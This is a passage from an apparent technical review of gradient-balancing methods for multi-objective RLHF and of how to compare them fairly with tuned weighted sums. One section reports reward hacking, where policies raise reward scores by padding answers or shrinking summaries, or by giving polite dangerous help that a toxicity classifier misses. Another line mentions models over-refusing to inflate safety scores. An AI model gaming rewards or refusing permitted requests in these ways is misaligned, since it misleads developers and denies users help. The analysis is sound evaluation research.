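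Estimates from different responses don't share this term, and their cosines look very different. *GUPO* (2026) compared the gradients of different prompts within ordinary GRPO minibatches and found a negative cosine in 262 of 563 pairs (46.5%). *CORD* (2026), which trains a shopping agent with reinforcement learning and distillation together, found a negative cosine between those two gradients in 48.2% of 2,741 minibatches. Both shares are close to 50%, as one would expect from noisy gradients that are nearly perpendicular. A negative cosine is thus not a sign that two objectives are at odds. Similarly, *Examining Common Paradigms in Multi-Task Learning* (Elich and Kirchdorfer, 2023) found no evidence in vision networks that conflicting angles are a special problem of multi-task learning, and pointed to differences in gradient size as the main distinguishing feature.

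Computing $\hat g_1$ and $\hat g_2$ on separate halves of the minibatch, as suggested earlier for CAGrad, also removes this bias. *Three-Way Trade-Off in Multi-Objective Learning* (2023) uses two independent samples in this way to get an unbiased gradient for MGDA's weight problem. To use every response for both rewards, the trainer must store four half-batch gradients instead of two. This needs no extra backward passes, but it takes another 28 GB in bf16 for a 7-billion-parameter model.

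An unbiased estimate of an inner product can still have the wrong sign in any one minibatch. The combined update can also stay biased, because the rules are nonlinear. *Improved Convergence Rates for Stochastic Multi-Gradient Descent which Close the Gap* (2026) notes that the basic stochastic version of MGDA controls this bias by enlarging the batch at every iteration. That would take a lot of compute in RLHF, because the policy has to generate a response for every extra example.

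Noise and Adam may together explain MGDA's 42-point loss. Once nearly every response earns the clarity reward, the clarity gradient is short and mostly noise. MGDA gives the shortest gradient the most weight, and Adam then enlarges the small, noisy result into a full-sized step. This is a guess, but it would be easy to check by logging MGDA's weights during training.

### A guarantee about scores

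Solving all of these problems would still guarantee only that the reward models' scores go up, and those scores can differ greatly from the intended qualities. This happened with Lu and Jiang's rewards, even though they chose simple rules to avoid the scoring errors of learned models. On IFEval, MGDA's perfect helpfulness score means that every answer reached 150 words. In the news summaries, the faithfulness reward measured how much of the summary's wording also appeared in the reference. It rose from 0.16 to 0.79 while the summaries shrank to about four tokens.

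The safety reward in their PKU-SafeRLHF runs came from a classifier that detects toxic language. The model scored 0.999 both before and after training. A model can politely explain how to do something dangerous without using any toxic language, so an update could satisfy the guarantee on this reward and still make the model less safe. Learned reward and cost models are much more accurate than a toxicity filter or a word count, but a policy can exploit their errors too, and a method that reliably raises both scores will then raise them through those errors as well.

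## Comparison with tuned weighted sums

PCGrad, MGDA and the other gradient rules produce a weighted sum of gradients whose weights change at every update. The natural baseline is a weighted sum with the best fixed weights, which a developer can look for by comparing several training runs. Beating equal weights is much weaker evidence for a gradient rule, because equal weights may be a poor choice for the scales of the rewards or for the balance the developer wants.

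### Why fixed weights can reach every trade-off in theory

Suppose the policy can assign any probabilities to the possible responses. Expected reward is then linear in those probabilities:

$$J_i(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r_i(x,y)\Big].$$

Every Pareto optimal policy maximises some weighted sum of the expected rewards with fixed, non-negative weights, because the set of achievable pairs $(J_1, J_2)$ is convex. If a biased coin decides which of two policies answers each prompt, the result is itself a policy, and its expected rewards lie on the straight line between those of the original two. Since the set is convex, each point on its Pareto front lies on a straight line that has the whole set on one side. The slope of that line gives weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ for which no policy has a higher $w_1 J_1 + w_2 J_2$ than the policy at that point.

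Adding a KL penalty to each objective doesn't change this conclusion, because the penalty on a mixture of two policies is never more than the average of their penalties. The conclusion also holds for DPO, whose loss is a convex function of the differences between the responses' log-probabilities.

Even so, finding the right weights can be awkward. In the earlier example of a prompt with two responses, the dangerous one scores 3 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, and the careful one scores 1 for each. Give helpfulness a weight of 1 and safety a weight of $w$. Below $w = 2$ the best policy always gives the dangerous response, and above 2 it never does. At exactly 2 every mixture is equally good, so no choice of weights makes one particular mixture the best.

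A KL penalty smooths this jump. If the reference model gives each response half the time, the best policy gives the dangerous one with probability

$$p = \sigma\!\left(\frac{2 - w}{\beta}\right).$$

With $\beta = 1$, raising the safety weight from 1 to 3 lowers this probability from 73% to 27%. With $\beta = 0.1$, the same drop occurs between weights of 1.9 and 2.1, so a sweep over whole numbers could easily miss the intermediate policies. The problem is milder on real training sets, because the policy shifts at different weights for different prompts, so the average changes more gradually.

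In *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Herman and Yu (2023) analysed this question for reinforcement learning in general. Lu and Jiang object that recovering the whole front in practice requires strong conditions on randomness and numerical stability. They add that the policies an autoregressive language model can represent do not form a convex set.

### When the network cannot mix policies

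That last objection is the main weakness of the convexity argument. Choosing between two networks by coin toss is a valid policy, but a single network of the same size may be unable to imitate it. Suppose a small network can reach only three outcomes for helpfulness and safety: (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). The outcome (4, 4) is Pareto optimal, but no weighted sum selects it because, with weights that add up to 1, it scores 4 and the better of the other two always scores at least 5.

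Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) proved in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that when a linear network is too small to fit all its tasks, fixed weights generally cannot reach the whole Pareto front. The solutions that fixed weights miss tend to be the balanced ones. Li and colleagues cite this limitation in arguing for GAPO.

A developer who could run both extreme models would average (5, 5) by tossing a coin to pick the model for each answer, which beats the balanced network's (4, 4) on both objectives. But half of the answers would come from the model that scores zero for safety, so many developers would still prefer the balanced network.

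Gradient rules differ in whether they can exploit such a dent. Consider a policy with one parameter $t$ between 0 and 1, where

$$J_1 = t^2, \qquad J_2 = (1-t)^2.$$

Every value of $t$ is Pareto optimal. The equally weighted sum has its minimum, 0.5, in the middle and rises to 1 at both ends, so training on it drives the policy to one end unless it starts exactly in the middle. Other fixed weights only move this unstable point. The two gradients are opposite everywhere between the ends, so MGDA, PCGrad and GAPO all leave the policy where it is. They can therefore hold a balance that no fixed weights would hold, but the developer cannot choose which one.

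CAGrad and RACO don't have this advantage when their radius is below 1. In the example, both keep moving in the same direction as the weighted sum they are anchored to. RACO's convergence theorem shows that it settles only at stationary points of the ordinary weighted loss, although Chen and colleagues argue that weighted losses favour some objectives at the expense of others "even under careful tuning". RACO might reach a better stationary point or get there sooner, but a dent in the front is no reason to expect either.

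It is unclear how much this matters for a model with billions of parameters, because a large language model can approximate a random choice between policies. For instance, the first few tokens it samples can determine whether the rest of the answer is cautious. LoRA, however, restricts the policies that training can reach, which makes dents in the Pareto front more likely.

### When one weight suits every update

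Weights that change between updates could also help during training, by improving both rewards at updates where a fixed weighted sum would lower one. How often this happens depends on how strongly the gradients conflict and how much their relative lengths vary.

Let $r$ be the length of the helpfulness gradient divided by that of the safety gradient, and let $\lambda$ be the weight on safety relative to helpfulness. When the gradients conflict, $g_1 + \lambda g_2$ improves both objectives if

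$$r\,|\cos\phi| \;<\; \lambda \;<\; \frac{r}{|\cos\phi|}.$$

If the cosine stays the same while $r$ varies during training, a single $\lambda$ works at every update as long as

$$\frac{r_{\max}}{r_{\min}} \;<\; \frac{1}{\cos^2\phi}.$$

When the cosine between two gradients is −0.2, the ratio of their lengths can vary by a factor of 25 before fixed weights stop improving both objectives. This factor falls to 4 at a cosine of −0.5 and to 1.2 at −0.9. When the gradients don't conflict, any positive weights improve both objectives.

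Weights that respond to the gradients should therefore matter most when the gradients conflict strongly or their relative lengths vary widely during training. Fang and colleagues measured mostly positive cosines in their helpfulness–safety runs, so any such benefit there should be small. These conditions are only first-order, though, and a method could still gain by giving a lagging objective more weight at the right time.

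### The dispute in multi-task learning

Multi-task researchers had this argument before the methods reached language models. In 2022, two groups reported that the benefits largely disappeared against better baselines.

*In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) tested the plain sum of the task losses, adding standard regularisation and stabilisation techniques from single-task training. This baseline matched or beat the specialised methods on common image benchmarks and on Meta-World, the robot-arm tasks that Yu and colleagues had used for PCGrad. Kurin and colleagues suggested that many of the specialised methods work partly as regularisers. If so, comparing them with a poorly regularised baseline would make them look better than they are.

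In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained language and vision models with many different fixed weights and compared the resulting trade-offs with those of the specialised methods. The specialised methods did not improve on what ordinary weighted training could achieve. A method could look better than one weighted sum simply because it had reached a different point on much the same trade-off front.

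Hu and colleagues partly answer this by showing that fixed weights can, in principle, miss some solutions. Their proof covers linear networks that are too small for their tasks, while Xin and colleagues tested deep networks, so the two findings are compatible. The GradNorm experiments also gave mixed results. Constant weights, set to their averages over a GradNorm run, did about as well as changing weights in the larger of two vision networks, but not in the smaller.

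Another reply is that summing losses can make optimisation slow even when a good solution exists. Vári-Kakas and colleagues make this point with their two-parameter test, where equal weights were much slower than MGDA-Decoupled to reach the shared optimum. But the test includes no other fixed weights. One of its losses is a simple bowl,

$$L_1 = \theta_1^2 + (\theta_2 - 1)^2,$$

whose only minimum is the shared optimum. Putting nearly all the weight on $L_1$ would lead Adam almost straight there. The slow run is thus evidence against equal weights and says little about the best fixed weights.

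### The baselines in six language-model studies

The language-model experiments have the same weakness. The table shows each study's baseline, whether the researchers tried several sets of weights, and whether the evaluator was separate from the training rewards. RACO and MGDA-Decoupled use DPO losses, and the other four studies use policy gradients.

| Study | Model size (parameters) | Weighted-sum baseline | Weights searched? | Separate evaluator? | Result against the baseline |
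| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Li and colleagues (GAPO) | 7B | PPO at four weightings | Partly | Not for the four weightings | P-GAPO better at the middle two, slightly worse at the outer two |
| He and Maghsudi (PAMA) | 125M, 1.5B, 7B | Fixed weights, values not given | None reported | No | Better on both rewards at 125M; at 7B, more harmless but shorter |
| Fang and colleagues (ORPG) | 4B | GRPO on the combined reward; plain sum of gradients | None reported | No | Better on both rewards |
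| Lu and Jiang | 1.5B–1.7B (main tests) | Equal weights | None reported | No | Varied with the model |
| Chen and colleagues (RACO) | 4B, 8B | Weighted DPO losses at up to five weightings | Yes | Mostly | Generally better trade-offs |
| Vári-Kakas and colleagues (MGDA-Decoupled) | 0.5B, 2.6B | Equally weighted DPO losses | None reported | Yes, GPT-4o | Ahead by 0.3 to 1.4 points |

Few of the policy-gradient studies repeated their training runs. Fang and colleagues trained each version three times. He and Maghsudi used eight seeds for their smallest model and one for each of the others. Lu and Jiang's main comparison shows a single training curve for each method, and Li and colleagues report a single score for each setting.

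**GAPO.** The four-point sweep is the closest of the policy-gradient comparisons to a tuned one, and its results were split. Li and colleagues left it out of their main comparison, which ranks methods by the average of the helpfulness and harmlessness scores. On PKU-SafeRLHF, GAPO with $p = 1$ averaged 7.70, compared with 6.64 for MGDA and 6.50 for Fast RL. An equally weighted sum of the rewards is the obvious baseline because, apart from the KL penalty, it trains for exactly this average, but the sweep included weights of 0.4 and 0.6 and not 0.5.

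**PAMA.** An experiment by He and Maghsudi with the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL shows how an untuned baseline can mislead. They trained the model to be funny and to write long answers. Training with the weighted sum made answers longer but did little for humour, while PAMA improved both. The length reward could reach about 29, and the humour reward came from a classifier. If length scores varied much more than humour scores, we would expect the weighted sum to fail this way. More weight on humour might have fixed it.

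**ORPG.** Fang and colleagues had a better starting point because they calibrated the reward models' scores on 512 held-out prompts before training, which makes weights of 1 and 1 reasonable. But the team tried five settings of ORPG's two constants, with three runs each, and did not report trying any other weights for the baseline.

ORPG's formula also suggests which fixed weights to test. Suppose one gradient is three times as long as the other and the cosine between them is 0.69, the average early in training. ORPG then weights the shorter gradient only about 1.11 times as much as the longer one. If ORPG works by finding a better constant balance, fixed weights of 1.1 for the shorter gradient and 1 for the longer should reproduce most of its gain, though it would be surprising for such a small change to have such a large effect. If the fixed weights didn't reproduce the gain, it would have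 to come from how ORPG's weights vary between minibatches or from some other part of the training setup.

Lu and Jiang also report no baseline with uneven fixed weights. They started every objective at a weight of about one third, although accuracy kept falling. While training Qwen3-1.7B-Base, their method raised accuracy's weight much faster than the other two, so fixed weights that favour accuracy would be an informative comparison. In the earlier study of dynamic reward weighting by Lu and colleagues, one fixed setting nearly matched the dynamic method.

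Chen and colleagues made the most thorough comparison, because they trained both RACO and the weighted DPO loss at several weightings and compared the resulting curves. However, they also searched for a good radius for RACO, which gave it an advantage in tuning.

**MGDA-Decoupled.** Vári-Kakas and colleagues chose equal weights because their four objectives came from the same dataset and had no natural ranking. That is sensible for a neutral baseline, but it doesn't show what other weights could achieve. Their results do include a useful comparison with GroupDRO, which changes the weights at every step using only the losses:

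$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta L_i}}{\sum_j w_j\, e^{\eta L_j}}.$$

An objective with a higher loss gains weight regardless of its gradient's direction. The table shows the win rate minus the loss rate against the reference answers, in percentage points, averaged over the four objectives.

| Method | Gemma-2-2b | Qwen2.5-0.5B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Equal fixed weights | 10.5 | −51.8 |
| GroupDRO | 10.5 | −51.6 |
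| MGDA-Decoupled | 11.0 | −51.1 |

Changing the weights alone had almost no effect. MGDA-Decoupled, which also uses the gradients, was 0.4 and 0.7 points ahead of equal weights. Differences this small could come from variation between training runs or from equal weights being slightly worse than the best weights.

### What a fair comparison would need

A fair test would normalise each reward with a mean and standard deviation measured once before training, then give every method the same normalised rewards, prompts, optimiser and KL penalty. It would include two versions of the weighted sum. The first would use a single combined surrogate, as developers normally do. The second would use a separate clipped surrogate for each reward and combine the gradients with fixed weights. The second version is needed to isolate the effect of the gradient rule, because in Fang and colleagues' experiments,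 separate surrogates and a different scaling of the advantages improved on ordinary GRPO without any gradient rule.

#### Equal budgets

The gradient method and the weighted sum should get the same number of GPU-hours, including tuning. Computing separate gradients makes each step roughly 30% longer when there is no separate KL pass, so three settings of a gradient method with three seeds each would take as long as about 11.7 runs of the ordinary weighted sum. That is enough to try five ratios of safety weight to helpfulness weight (¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4) once each, and then train each of the best two with three new seeds. The new seeds matter because the best result from five single runs is partly due to luck.

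A gradient method that only matches the best fixed weights would still be useful if it did so in one run, because the developer would avoid searching for those weights. To show this, researchers would have to set the method's own constants, such as CAGrad's radius or GradNorm's exponent, in advance.

The number of seeds should depend on the expected effect size. Fang and colleagues' plain-sum and PCGrad runs had standard deviations of about 0.07 on the Useful score. With three runs per method, the difference between two averages has a standard error of about 0.06, so the comparison could detect a gain of 0.2 but not one of 0.05.

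#### Whole fronts and new judges

A single average score hides the trade-off between rewards, so the test should compare Pareto fronts. Suppose two weighted-sum runs score (6, 8) and (8, 5) for helpfulness and safety, and a gradient method scores (7.2, 6.6). On the straight line between the weighted-sum results, a helpfulness score of 7.2 corresponds to a safety score of 6.2, so the gradient method looks 0.4 points better on safety. But choosing at random between the two weighted-sum policies, with suitable probabilities, would already reach the line on average, and a policy trained with intermediate weights might well lie above it. Researchers should train that policy before concluding that the gradient method is better.

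The judges should not be the reward models used in training. One judge could select the weights on validation prompts, and human raters or an unrelated model could score the final policies on different prompts. Safety tests should include harmless requests that sound dangerous, to catch models that raise their safety scores by refusing too much. These tests also need more prompts than the 83 in GAPO's GPT-4o test. With about 1,100 prompts, a win rate near 50% would have a standard error of 1.5 percentage points.

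#### Replaying the weights

The most informative control would reuse the gradient method's own weights. During a run, the trainer records the coefficients on $g_1$ and $g_2$ at every update. It then trains new policies from the same starting model, with different seeds, in two ways:

- **Average replay** uses the average of the recorded coefficients throughout. If it matches the original method, the method's benefit was finding good constants.
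- **Schedule replay** uses the recorded coefficients in their original order. It keeps any gradual shift between helpfulness and safety but no longer responds to the current gradients. If it matches the original method and average replay doesn't, the timing of the shift matters, and a developer could set a similar schedule by hand.

The original method must beat both average replay and schedule replay to provide good evidence that reacting to the gradients at each step helps. Both replays can use one combined surrogate and a single backward pass, but they should also be run with separate clipping so that clipping can't explain the difference. In the two-parameter example, PCGrad's ratio of safety weight to helpfulness weight falls from 2.25 to 1.4 when the helpfulness gradient halves. A constant ratio of 1.8 improves both objectives before and after the change, so average replay would probably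 do about as well as PCGrad in this example.
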